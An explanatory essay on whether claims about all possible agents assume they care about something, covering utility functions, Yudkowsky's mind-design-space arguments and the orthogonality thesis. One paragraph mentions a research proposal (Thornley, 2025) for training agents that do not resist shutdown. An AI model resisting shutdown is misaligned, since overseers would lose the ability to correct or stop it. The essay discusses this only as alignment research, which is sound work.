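# Reasoning about all possible agents: what a general claim about minds may assume about what agents care about

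## What it means to reason about all possible agents

In philosophy, economics and computer science, an agent is broadly a system that selects actions. People are agents, and so on most accounts are dogs, companies and some computer programs. Philosophers and AI researchers often argue about agents in general, and some of their arguments are meant to hold for every agent that could exist, including kinds nobody has met or built. They might conclude, for example, that any intelligent agent would protect itself, gather resources or keep its options open. Critics reply that this follows only if the agent cares how the future turns out, which the definition of an agent doesn't guarantee. To care about something, in this sense, is to prefer that it be one way and not another, which doesn't require feeling. The dispute is over whether an argument can cover every possible agent without assuming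 anything about what agents care about. The question came up in these terms in a forum exchange over a post titled *Orthogonality Thesis is wrong*, but it is much older and extends well beyond that forum.

### The basic terms

A commuter who takes the bus instead of her bicycle is an agent because she chooses one action over another. Some definitions are broader. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in a section headed *Agents*, counts anything that acts in an environment, and its examples include a worm, a lamp, the wind and gravity. (The second edition's version of the passage, in *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, drops the wind and gravity and adds a corporation.) The textbook distinguishes purposive agents, which prefer some states of the world to others and try to bring about the ones they prefer most, and calls everything else "nature".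 It treats the claim that a dog is purposive as a modelling assumption, appropriate for some applications and unnecessary for others.

A preference ranks one thing above another, as when a diner would rather have mushroom pizza than onion pizza. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes final goals as "purposes", and *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* describes them as the ultimate objectives that agents aim for. Suppose a commuter is running to catch a bus. She wants the bus to get to work, and the work to pay for food and a warm flat. If asked for further reasons, she runs out of answers around that point, because nobody needs an ulterior motive for wanting to be comfortable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes this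 as a "Why?" game, which typically ends with answers such as comfort, survival or the absence of pain.

A ranking of outcomes does not always settle which action to choose. Suppose someone likes a picnic in the sun best, the cinema next, and a picnic in the rain least. If there is an even chance of rain, her ranking doesn't settle whether she should choose the picnic or the cinema, because it doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. A utility function does show this, by assigning a number to each outcome, say 10, 6 and 0. If the probability of rain is *p*, the picnic has an expected utility of 10(1 − *p*), and the cinema is the better choice when *p* is above 0.4. If the cinema had a utility of only 2, her ranking would be the same, but the cinema would be the better choice only when *p* was above 0.8. Arbital's *Standard agent properties*, a page on a reference site about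 AI alignment, therefore requires an agent's preferences to be quantitative and not merely ordered, so that they can be combined with probabilities. An agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility is a utility maximiser. No agent with limited computing power can examine every possible action, so literal maximisation is to be expected only in very simple cases, according to the same page.

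A utility function can assign numbers to future states or to histories. A future state is the condition of the world after a course of action is over. A tenant who wants her flat clean by the time her parents arrive cares about a future state, and she does not mind whether she, her brother or a hired cleaner does the work. A history is a whole course of events, including the agent's own actions. A hiker who wants to climb a mountain on foot cares about a history. A cable car would take her to the same summit in time for the same view, but taking it would not satisfy her.

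Steven Byrnes, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, distinguishes preferences over future states from other preferences by what can influence a decision. If an agent choosing between courses of action A and B has preferences over future states, only the state of the world after the course of action (or, more typically, long after it) can influence its choice. With other preferences, what happens during the course of action can influence the choice too. A history can be written as *h* = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, …, *s*ₜ), where each *s* is a state and each *a* an action. A utility function over final states depends only on *s*ₜ, so it assigns the same utility to any two histories that end in the same state. A utility function over histories may depend on every term. Preferences over final states are therefore a fairly small special case of preferences over histories.

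The distinction between preferences about histories and preferences about late states is less sharp than the symbols suggest. A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of a late state also determines what came before it. One could then rewrite a preference about histories as a preference about late states by scoring each state according to whether it occurs in a favoured history. This works if a "state" includes every trace of the past, including the hiker's footprints. Most people who speak of caring about outcomes have a less detailed description of the state in mind, and the distinction is useful at that level of detail.

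Preferences over whole histories have a proposed practical use. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training artificial agents to have preferences only between trajectories, or histories, of the same length. Such an agent can prefer one long history to another long one, or one short history to another short one, but it has no preference between a long history and a short one. The proposal aims to produce agents that do not resist shutdown, and it depends on a feature of the whole history, its length.

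### Three assumptions about caring

An argument about agents may assume that an agent cares about something at all, that it cares about a certain kind of thing, or that it wants particular things. It is easy to slip from one assumption to another without noticing, because in human life they occur together. Anyone we meet cares about something, and usually about her own future among other things.

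An agent might not care about anything at all. For example, a robot that rolls dice to pick its next movement selects actions but prefers no result to any other. A more interesting case is a system that reasons well and still wants nothing. *Alignment is not intelligent*, a post from the same debate as the forum exchange, begins with such a system, which has circumstances and available actions but no goal. The post does not accept that all outcomes are therefore equally good to the system. Whether or not they are, an argument that opens with "whatever the agent wants" leaves this system out, unless it gives a reason why a system that can reason must want something.

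An agent that cares about something might care about future states or about histories, and which one we assume can change how we describe the same behaviour. Byrnes discusses an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a restaurant customer repeatedly pays a cent to swap one pizza for another, then pays again to swap back. The customer is wasting his money if he cares about which pizza he ends up with, but spending it well if he has no interest in pizza and enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen.

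An agent may also care about its own acts. Many people will not lie even when they are sure that a lie would get them what they want and that nobody would find out. Such a preference is about the small part of the history that the agent performs, and it need not depend on anything that follows.

An agent may care only about its sensory input. It would be like a driver who only wants to stop hearing a rattle in the engine, and is satisfied once the radio drowns it out. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for a general-purpose agent whose goals can only be direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would not be easy to rework that design so that the agent cared about the number of diamonds in its environment. An argument that starts from what agents want the world to be like therefore does not obviously apply to AIXI-tl.

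General arguments about agents most often leave open the particular things an agent wants, and this is deliberate. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, these can vary widely, with more or less any final goal compatible with more or less any level of intelligence. But an argument can leave particular wants open and still assume a good deal about caring. One example is the advice that savings will help, whatever you want your life to look like in ten years. This applies to would-be farmers and would-be novelists alike, but it assumes that you want something and that what you want is a state of affairs ten years off. The advice is no use to someone whose only concern is to keep today's promises.

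### Three definitions of "agent"

How much of this is an assumption depends on what "agent" means, and writers in this area use the word in at least three ways.

The most demanding definition comes from the wiki of LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI. *Agent*, by Kaj_Sotala, Alex_Altair and Ruby, defines a rational agent as "an entity which has a utility function". The entity also has beliefs about its surroundings, evaluates the consequences of its possible actions, and picks the one with the most utility. This definition makes it trivially true that every agent cares about something, because a system without a utility function is not an agent. It is vaguer about what kind of thing an agent can care about. Evaluating consequences suggests that what matters is what an action leads to, but the wording doesn't settle whether the action itself counts as one of its consequences. Another page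 on the wiki, Yudkowsky's *Standard agent properties*, is broader. It allows preferences over "events or states of the world", and an event can happen in the middle of a course of action. Neither page makes any assumption about which particular things an agent wants.

The revision log on LessWrong shows that the first version of the entry required only that an agent "has preferences", and that an editor later replaced preferences with "a utility function". The picnicker, who can rank her three outcomes but has no numbers for them, meets the old definition but not the new one. An early version also acknowledged that economists first used the concept to model humans, who often do not reason in the most rational way, so the original examples of agents may no longer qualify.

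The entry then gives a broader definition from a standard AI textbook, on which an agent is anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. This definition doesn't require an agent to care about anything. Kaj_Sotala and colleagues also report a dispute over whether a highly capable AI could be a mere tool or would necessarily be an agent carrying out its goals. According to them, Yudkowsky holds that every intelligence is necessarily an agent because it has to select correct beliefs from a much larger space of incorrect ones. If he is right, requiring an agent to pursue something excludes no intelligent system, but if a system can select beliefs well without wanting anything, the requirement excludes some intelligent systems.

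Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, starts from the observer and defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. A person playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits, or from its program on the assumption that it runs as designed, but the best chess computers were already too complex for either method to be practical. The player's best hope is to ask what move would be most rational for something that wants to win. Dennett calls this third way of predicting the intentional stance. It also works on animals. If a mouse sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict that it will go towards the cheese by ascribing to it a desire to eat and a desire to avoid the cat.

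*True Believers* sets out a four-step procedure for predicting what a thing will do. First, we decide to treat it as a rational agent. Second, we work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Third, we work out what desires it ought to have on the same grounds. Fourth, we predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. What the thing is made of does not matter, or "whatever its innards", as Dennett puts it in his own summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988).

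This makes the class of agents large, which worries Dennett. One could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and the prediction would always be right. Dennett excludes the lectern because the stance adds no predictive power. We already knew that it would do nothing, and made up beliefs and desires to fit. A thermostat is a harder case, and Dennett is willing to grant it a few belief-like states as the most degenerate kind of intentional system. Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), stresses how permissive the test is, since any object passes if the stance is a useful way to predict it.

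Dennett's definition builds in caring, but only in a thin sense. In 1971 he expressly declined to claim that intentional systems "really" have beliefs and desires; by 1981 he held that being reliably predictable through ascriptions of beliefs and desires is all there is to having them. The definition places no limit on what the desires are about. Particular desires come from his rule that we should ascribe the desires a system ought to have. For people, these include survival, food, comfort and other familiar desires. For the inhabitants of a distant planet, Dennett relies on natural selection to indicate what they need, and adds that we cannot suppose that they normally desire their own destruction. That is reasonable for creatures that evolved, but it gives less guidance about a mind with some other origin, and "normally" allows for exceptions even among evolved creatures.

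A third usage applies "agent" to any program with broad mental abilities, whether or not it has goals. This is practical because people who worry about very capable machines want to know what those machines would do, and whether they count as agents is a side issue. Arbital similarly argues that defining "intelligence" to exclude a machine that wants only paperclips would not make the machine any less powerful. Broad ability may turn out to require goals of some sort, but anyone using this definition has to argue for that, whereas the LessWrong definition makes having goals part of being an agent.

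These classes do not fit neatly inside one another. A chess computer is an intentional system but lacks broad mental abilities. A very capable program with inconsistent preferences might count as an agent under the broad-abilities definition but not be a utility maximiser. People who use different definitions can therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether "every agent cares about something" is a truism, a discovery or a mistake.

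### "Is" and "ought"

Disputes about caring often draw on a distinction made by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume between what is and what ought to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* recounts his complaint that moral writers move from "is" statements to "ought" statements without remark, a deduction that seemed to him "altogether inconceivable". In the dominant twentieth-century reading, this is a thesis of logic, known as "Hume's Law", that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. Other interpreters read the passage more modestly, for instance as saying that people cannot first discover virtue and vice by reasoning alone and need some input from feeling.

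Arbital uses the weather to illustrate the gap between "is" and "ought". You can see through the window that the sun is shining, and work out from some physics that it is warmer outside than it would otherwise be. To conclude "I ought to go outside", you also need a premise such as "it is better to be warm than cold". *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares the orthogonality thesis to Hume's related view that reason and morality are independent, though the thesis applies the idea more narrowly, to intelligence and final goals.

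In Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought", claims about what an agent wants are "is" claims. "She prefers to be warm" describes a person, and together with the facts about sunlight it helps to predict that she will go out. She may keep preferring the cold whether or not it is true that "she ought to prefer to be warm".

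## Claims about all minds, some minds and most minds

The form of a general claim determines what counts as good evidence for it. "Some agent cares about nothing" and "every agent cares about something" contradict each other, so exactly one of them is true. Describing a single agent that cares about nothing is enough to establish the first, but establishing the second requires ruling out all such agents, including those nobody has thought of.

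### Five forms of claim

An existential claim holds that at least one possible agent has some property. One example proves it, and the example need not be typical, likely or useful. Refuting it requires showing that no possible agent has the property.

A claim that every possible agent has some property is universal, and one counterexample refutes it. Examples that fit the claim don't prove it unless they include every possible agent. A proof therefore usually starts from something all agents have in common, such as meeting the definition of an agent. "No agent would ever do that" is also a universal claim, although it sounds more cautious.

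A claim about most agents can be true despite many counterexamples, but it needs a way of counting. "Most dogs are friendly" is about the dogs that exist, which we could in principle count. There is no such population of possible minds. In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many of them. In an infinite set, a proportion can depend on the order in which we count. In the usual order, every second whole number is even. If we instead list the numbers as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, every number still appears exactly once, but only one in three is even. So anyone who claims that most possible minds have a property, or who relies on a probability distribution over goals, has to say how they weight the possibilities.

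A conditional claim holds that every agent meeting a stated condition has some property, so it is a universal claim about a smaller class. For example, a person who doesn't care where she wakes up is no counterexample to "Everyone who wants to be in Paris by morning has a reason to look up the trains." This makes conditional claims easier to defend. But to apply one to an agent we are worried about, we still have to show that the agent meets the condition, and if no agent does, the claim is true but useless.

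Finally, a claim may be about one architecture, or way of building an agent. We can often prove such a claim by inspecting the design, for example that AIXI-tl can only have goals about its sensory data. Arbital points out that this restriction does not refute the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that at least one possible agent combine a given goal with high intelligence. AIXI-tl would refute the claim that every architecture can take every goal, but the thesis doesn't include that claim.

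### The argument from the number of possible minds

The phrase "the space of possible minds" comes from the computer scientist Aaron Sloman. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Murray Shanahan (2018) explains that this space includes the minds that have evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every sort of artificial mind we might build.

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, a June 2008 essay now on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks the reader to picture this space as a map on which all human beings fit into a tiny dot. Around the dot is a region of minds that may be much smarter than ours but would still be people in some sense we understand, and around that is a region for whatever those minds might grow into. The rest of the map is for minds in general. On this picture, someone who asks what "AIs" will want is treating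 almost the whole map as one species, even though two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

Yudkowsky then considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, about as much as an ordinary phone can store. There are 2 to the trillionth power strings of exactly that length, a number with about 301 billion digits. A universal claim about these minds therefore has that many chances to be false, and an existential claim has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concludes that we should resist saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do it.

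He also thinks people are tempted to generalize about all minds because they imagine themselves in a mind's place, ask what they would do, and assume that minds in general would do the same. Or they imagine a mind doing something strange, think of the reasons they would not do it themselves, and conclude that no such mind could exist.

Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* gives a milder version. If a designer of minds faces at least a billion yes/no choices, there are at least 2 to the billionth power designs, and a claim about all of them is much more dubious than a claim about at least one. This still allows claims about most designs. It also suggests that if most designs have a property we dislike, we may be able to find an unusual design that lacks it.

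Yudkowsky introduced the contrast between humans and AIs with ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. In the comments on the forum version of *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Phil Goetz agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but objected that a shared building block is poor evidence of similarity. Every English document contains the word "the", but this does not make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than like a foreign play.

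### Arguments that would convince every mind

A day later, Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to persuasion in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, also on Read the Sequences. The claim that an argument would convince every possible mind is universal, so by his count it has 2 to the trillionth power chances to be false. He infers that for any argument, however convincing we find it, at least one possible mind would reject it.

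The essay then gives a better reason, which does not depend on counting. Suppose a mind contains a transistor that outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts a certain argument. We could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor. When the transistor is about to output +3 volts, a little gray man climbs out of the trapdoor and sets the output to −3 volts, so the mind does not accept the argument. Anyone who still insists that the argument must convince this mind has to suppose that something outside the system will stop the little man. In Yudkowsky's view, people do half-suppose this, because they picture a reasonable ghost inside the machine who reads the code and can overrule it. But there is only the code, and whether an argument is convincing depends on the mind that processes it.

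This is stronger than the counting argument because it gives a method for constructing, from any mind that accepts a given argument, a particular system that doesn't accept it. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] No Universally Compelling Arguments*, reposted a summary of the general point that, since minds are physical processes, it is theoretically possible to specify one that draws any conclusion in response to any argument.

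The result is about persuasion and doesn't affect what is true. The sky is still blue even if some possible mind can never come to believe it. Yudkowsky himself concludes that validity and objectivity cannot depend on convincing every physically possible mind. The example of the little gray man also doesn't refute someone who holds only that every mind that reasons well would accept her argument, because a mind built to reject one of its own conclusions may not reason well.

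An example from the same essay shows why such a condition has to be chosen with care. Two minds watch someone draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One puts the probability that the next ball will be red at 5/7, and the other puts it at 2/7. Both obey Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, but they began with different assumptions about the barrel. The claim "Every mind that obeys Bayes's rule expects red" is therefore false, and making it true would require adding a condition on what the minds believed beforehand.

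Even so, there may be limits to how far one mind can differ from another. In the sequel, *Created Already In Motion* (2008), Yudkowsky retells a dialogue by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts two premises of a geometrical proof but not the conclusion. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise agrees but still doesn't accept the conclusion, so Achilles has to ask for yet another premise. This can go on forever, because the tortoise can believe a rule of inference without applying it. Some process in the tortoise must actually draw the conclusion, and no argument can give such a process to something that lacks one, such as a rock.

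Yudkowsky extends this from belief to action. Suppose a mind believes that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is "fuzzle", a made-up word, and that there is a toddler on the tracks. The mind will do nothing unless it already has a mechanism that sends whatever it judges fuzzle to the part that controls its movements. Adding the belief that one ought to do fuzzle things doesn't help, for the same reason that Achilles' extra premises didn't. So an agent could agree with us about what is good and have no motivation to act on it, and anyone who argues that reasoning alone can make every agent care about its future has to explain where the mechanism comes from.

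### Why a large number is not a probability

The product of any whole number and the next one is even, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. This reason covers all of the infinitely many whole numbers, so the claim would be no more likely to be false if there were more of them. The same is true of a claim about all minds that is supported by a reason covering every mind.

The word "chances" suggests a lottery. If each of *N* designs had a probability *q* of having some property, independently of the others, the probability that at least one had it would be 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. When *N* is 2 to the trillionth power, at least one design is practically certain to have the property, even if *q* is only one in 10^100. But if *q* is zero, the probability is zero whatever *N* is. The size of the space gives us only *N*, so we need some other reason to believe that *q* is above zero.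 The designs also aren't independent the way lottery tickets are. If one design lacks a property because it is impossible for any design to have it, every other design lacks it for the same reason.

*N* is also uncertain. Most strings of a trillion bits presumably specify nothing anyone would call a mind, so Yudkowsky's figure is closer to an upper limit on the number of minds than to a count of them. A far smaller number would hardly affect the strength of his argument.

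Every mind has some properties simply because it is a mind. If a mind is by definition something that processes information, then every mind processes information, however large the space of possible minds is. Yudkowsky allows for such cases when he writes that almost any "logically consistent property" belongs to at least one mind, since a mind that processes no information would contradict the definition. But this means we have to establish that a property is consistent with being a mind before we can use the size of the space to argue that some mind has it. Disputes about caring are usually about that consistency. One side thinks a mind that cares about nothing is possible, the other thinks it is a contradiction in terms, and agreeing on the number of bits would not settle which is right.

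The counting argument is more useful as a warning about how much to trust a claim before we have evidence for it. If a stranger picks a key at random from a very large bunch, we should doubt that it will open the door until we see the door open. Likewise, the size of the space of possible minds is a reason to distrust a hunch that all minds must love company, but not a reason to give up a proof of it, though someone with a proof might check it again.

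Arbital discusses a further objection, that the argument proves too much. Suppose a sceptic thinks it very strange for a mind to want only paperclips. She hears that there are so many possible minds that some must want only paperclips, and replies that by the same reasoning some must believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Perhaps some do, but she may still think that such a mind would be weak, defective in other ways, complicated to specify, or unlikely ever to occur, and she may think the same of the mind that wants only paperclips.

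Arbital concedes that, for someone who does not already believe the orthogonality thesis, the size of the space of possible minds supports at most what it calls the "Ultraweak" version. On this version, some mind in the space wants paperclips, but it might be too feeble to make one. People who worry about artificial agents are worried about capable ones, so their argument requires a mind with both the goal and the ability to achieve it. A large space guarantees such a mind only if goals and ability can vary independently, which the sceptic doubts. Arbital answers the sceptic with other arguments, including one from Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought".

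### A space of eight designs

Claims about all minds, some minds and most minds are easier to compare when there are few enough possible designs to check by hand. Suppose designs differ only in whether they plan ahead, whether they rank future states, and whether they rank their own acts. These three yes/no features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 designs.

| Design | Plans ahead | Ranks future states | Ranks its own acts | Example |
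|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A traveller plans her way home and won't dodge the fare |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | A traveller plans her way home and dodges the fare if that helps |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | A man plans his week so as to break no promise, whatever comes of it |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | A program works out where every road leads but has no destination |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | A girl hopes for sun tomorrow and won't tell a lie today, but plans for neither |
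| 6 | No | Yes | No | A boy hopes for sun tomorrow and leaves it at that |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | A witness tells the truth out of habit |
| 8 | No | No | No | A robot rolls dice to pick its next movement |

The existential claim "Some design plans ahead without ranking future states" is true because the man with the promises does this. The universal claim "Every design ranks something" is false because designs 4 and 8 rank nothing. "Most designs rank something" is true if we count each design once, since six of the eight do. It would be false of the machines in a warehouse filled with thousands of dice-rolling robots.

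The conditional claim "every design that plans ahead ranks something" is also false, but only because design 4 plans ahead without ranking anything. Design 8 is not a counterexample, because the robot doesn't plan. Some claims cover only one architecture. For example, machines that cannot plan or represent the future do not rank future states. Only designs 7 and 8 could have this architecture, so the claim doesn't apply to the other six designs.

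Someone might object to design 4 in either of two ways. She might say that planning means working out how to get something, so a program with no destination isn't planning. That would exclude design 4 by definition. Or she might say that such a program would have no reason to examine one road before another and would never get anywhere. That is a claim about how planning works, and it might be wrong. If either objection is right, seven designs are left, and "every design that plans ahead ranks something" becomes true because design 4 was its only counterexample. The claim was about the whole space even before design 4 was excluded, since it means "every design either ranks something or does not plan".

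The objection establishes less than the objector may think. "Every design ranks something" is still false, because the dice-rolling robot is still a counterexample. "Every design that plans ahead ranks future states" is also false, because the man who cares only about keeping his promises plans ahead without ranking future states. An argument that any planner would store supplies for the future needs a separate reason to exclude him. The reason for excluding design 4 doesn't apply, since he has something to plan for.

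The exclusion also affects claims about most designs. Before it, two of the four planners ranked future states. Now two of the three do, so "most planners rank future states" has become true, although none of the remaining planners has changed.

We can also make the space much bigger without making it more informative. If we add forty yes/no features that have nothing to do with caring, such as whether the machine has a red casing, the seven designs become about 7.7 trillion. "Every design that plans ahead ranks something" is still true of all of them. If we put design 4 back, there are about 1.1 trillion counterexamples to the claim, but they are all the same program with different combinations of the added features.

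Multiplying 2 by 2 by 2 gives the right number of designs only if the three features can combine freely, which the objector to design 4 denies. If planning requires ranking something, only seven of the eight designs are possible. Arbital's billion yes/no choices give 2 to the billionth power designs on the same assumption. The multiplication therefore can't show that a mind could plan without wanting anything, because it already assumes that this is possible.

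### Where minds end

People in this debate distrust excluding a design by definition, often rightly. Yudkowsky ends his essay on design space by remarking that one could always say that anything that behaves differently is "by definition" not a mind, and that he has seen people try this. If defenders of a universal claim about minds can dismiss every counterexample this way, nothing can refute the claim. But the claim still needs some boundary on what counts as a mind, because otherwise rocks and lampshades would refute it.

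One reader of the forum version asked what Yudkowsky meant by a mind, since he had said only that minds are optimisation processes (roughly, processes that search for whatever scores well by some standard), that human brains are minds, and that evolution is not one. The reader suggested dropping the word. AIXI, the idealised agent on which AIXI-tl is based, was especially hard to classify. Yudkowsky thought it was arguably not a mind, because for something with infinite power it was "awfully stupid" and could not even recognise itself in a mirror. Shane Legg asked whether anybody had proved this, and said that intuitions about such machines are often wrong.

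Legg also noted that AIXI is uncomputable, so no actual computer could run it. This is a second reason to doubt that it belongs on the map of possible minds. AIXI is possible in the sense that its mathematical description is consistent, but not in the sense that anyone could build it. If AIXI lacks some property, that may refute the claim that every conceivable mind has the property without affecting the claim that every mind that could run on a real machine has it.

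In the 1984 paper that gave the space of possible minds its name, Sloman argues that this space is "not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". Ball (2022) quotes the paper at length in an excerpt from *The Book of Minds*. Sloman starts from the variety we can already see among adults and infants, chimpanzees and mice, and computers that are identical except for the programs they run. He then argues that we should give up the idea of one major boundary between things with minds and things without. He also rejects a smooth scale with people at one end and thermostats at the other, because the space has many discontinuities and many extremes.

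If Sloman is right, "all minds" does not refer to a definite class. He proposes classifying systems by their abilities instead, including those exercised internally, such as recognising a face or solving a problem. We would then replace a claim about every mind with a claim about every system that can, for example, predict the results of its actions or remember what it did yesterday. We can then work out which claims apply to a thermostat without first deciding whether it has a mind.

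## Which agents the orthogonality thesis is about

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, though people sometimes take it for a description of what intelligent agents are like. Bostrom writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes meet at a right angle, and a point can lie anywhere along one axis whatever its position on the other. Each point on Bostrom's graph stands for an agent with a certain level of intelligence and a certain final goal. One might be a brilliant agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and another a dim agent with the same goal.

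### Bostrom's definition and his exceptions

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A burglar who plans a perfect robbery is intelligent in this sense, whether or not the loot is worth having. Some philosophers think that certain desires are irrational in themselves, such as complete indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no side on that. He needs only the weaker claim that someone with such a desire could still be very good at planning.

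The thesis covers "more or less" any combination of intelligence and goals, and Bostrom mentions some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complicated motives. An agent may also have to connect a goal to its decision-making before it counts as having the goal, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. These limits mostly exclude low intelligence paired with elaborate goals. An intelligent mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may also not stay intelligent for long.

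Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which agents are logically possible. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent a goal of our choosing might still be hard in practice, even if we knew how to build the intelligent part.

Hume's theory of motivation would support the thesis. It holds that beliefs never move anyone to act unless a desire is also present, so an agent could learn every truth about morality without wanting anything new. But Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. An agent might be highly intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire, although it still steers towards a goal. So the agents on his graph all pursue something,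 though they need not care about anything in the way people do.

### Weak and strong forms

Arbital uses an example to separate two forms of the thesis. If aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip we made, we could work out how to make a great many without special trouble. The weak form is that, since we could do this for pay, some possible agent makes paperclips because it wants them. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to examine itself, and can be at least as good at making paperclips as we would be if the aliens were paying us.

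The strong form would be false if, for example, an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, and this failure made it a worse planner. The weak form could still be true. Both forms exempt goals that nobody could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table even and odd at the same time.

Arbital limits the exemption for unachievable goals to the difficulty of finding actions that achieve them. So if an agent found it very hard to keep wanting paperclips while it rewrote its own program, a defender of the thesis couldn't call paperclips an unachievable goal and exempt them. If staying devoted to paperclips turned out to be harder than staying devoted to kindness, that would count against the thesis.

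### The proof by construction

The most direct argument for the thesis describes an agent and leaves a blank for its goal. The agent considers every policy π, a policy being a rule for what to do in each situation it might meet. For each policy it estimates the probability of every history *h* that might follow, written P(*h* | π). It then outputs the policy with the highest expected utility:

π* = argmax over π of Σ P(*h* | π) · U(*h*)

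The sum runs over all histories. The utility function U is the blank, and any assignment of numbers to histories can fill it.

Such an agent might run a factory with a fixed supply of wire. It predicts that policy A would yield 1,000 paperclips and no pins, policy B no paperclips and 1,500 pins, and policy C 700 paperclips and 900 pins. If U is the number of paperclips, the agent chooses A. If U is the number of pins, it chooses B, and if U is the total number of objects, it chooses C. Its predictions, and therefore their accuracy, are the same for all three goals.

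As Arbital points out, the agent only has to answer factual questions, such as how many paperclips a policy would produce. It can find the policy that produces the most paperclips without believing that paperclips are good or having any opinion about value. Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought" supports the thesis on this point.

No such agent could run in our world, because examining every policy and every history would take more computing power than the agent's whole environment contains. The simplest formulas also describe agents that cannot modify themselves, so someone could suspect that an agent able to reflect on its own workings would be driven to a particular goal. Later work on "tiling agents", which can approve successors that share their goals, produced formulas for agents that do reflect. According to Arbital, the running time of these formulas as of early 2017 was roughly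 doubly exponential in the size of the statements the agents considered. If a problem of size *n* takes 2^(2^*n*) steps, size 5 takes about 4 billion steps and size 6 about 18 billion billion. Agents this slow are useless in practice, but U remained a free choice in all these designs. Someone who thinks that every practical AI would come to value all sentient life has to explain why engineers could make the calculation efficient for that goal but never for paperclips.

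### Why the proof can use a narrow class

The agents in the proof are all utility maximisers, unlike people and many of the AI systems we know how to build. This doesn't weaken the proof, because the thesis claims only that for more or less every goal, *at least one* possible agent pursues it with great intelligence. A single design with a slot for the goal supplies one such agent for each goal. AIXI-tl, whose goals are purely sensory, is not a counterexample, because the thesis doesn't claim that every design can have every goal.

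To refute the thesis, a critic must find a goal that no intelligent agent could have, or many such goals, since the thesis allows for exceptions. For each goal, the critic must rule out every agent design, including those without a utility function, whereas a defender needs only one design that could have the goal. Suppose somebody proved that every sufficiently intelligent utility maximiser ends up caring about other people. The proof by construction would fail, but the thesis might still be true, because a capable agent of some other kind might want only paperclips.

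Defenders lose this advantage when they make claims about what intelligent agents in general would do, or what the agents we actually build will do. An argument based only on utility maximisers doesn't support conclusions about other kinds of agents.

A commenter on Arbital's page suspected that defenders of the thesis switch between claims in this way. He thought they defended a version that was true but useless, then relied on a useful version that was implausible. His example was an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Defenders had told him that such preferences don't count as goals. He replied that a better understanding of intelligence might exclude other goals too, and that the thesis is a tautology if "goals" just means whatever goals a powerful agent can have. He compared arguing from the vast number of possible minds to claiming that some integer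 must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers.

The proof by construction justifies excluding circular preferences better than the counting argument does. The proof requires a utility function, and circular preferences would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which no numbers satisfy. The proof covers only goals that a utility function can express, such as a preference for paperclips.

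### What the thesis leaves out

An agent with no goal can't be plotted on Bostrom's graph. We can try to represent it in the formula by setting U to zero for every history. Every policy then scores the same, although the agent predicts as well as before. We could call this an intelligent agent that wants nothing, or a prediction program attached to an idle decision rule. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle which description is right, so it supports neither the claim that every intelligent agent must want something nor the claim that some intelligent agent wants nothing.

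In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper defending the thesis, Stuart Armstrong explicitly assumes that AIs have goals. He defines an artificial intelligence as an algorithm that can achieve goals in varied and general situations, so a capable system without goals is not an AI in his sense. His informal test is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, if an agent ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. By this test alone, a marble would also have the goal of reaching the bottom of a bowl, but the definition excludes the marble because it can't do anything else.

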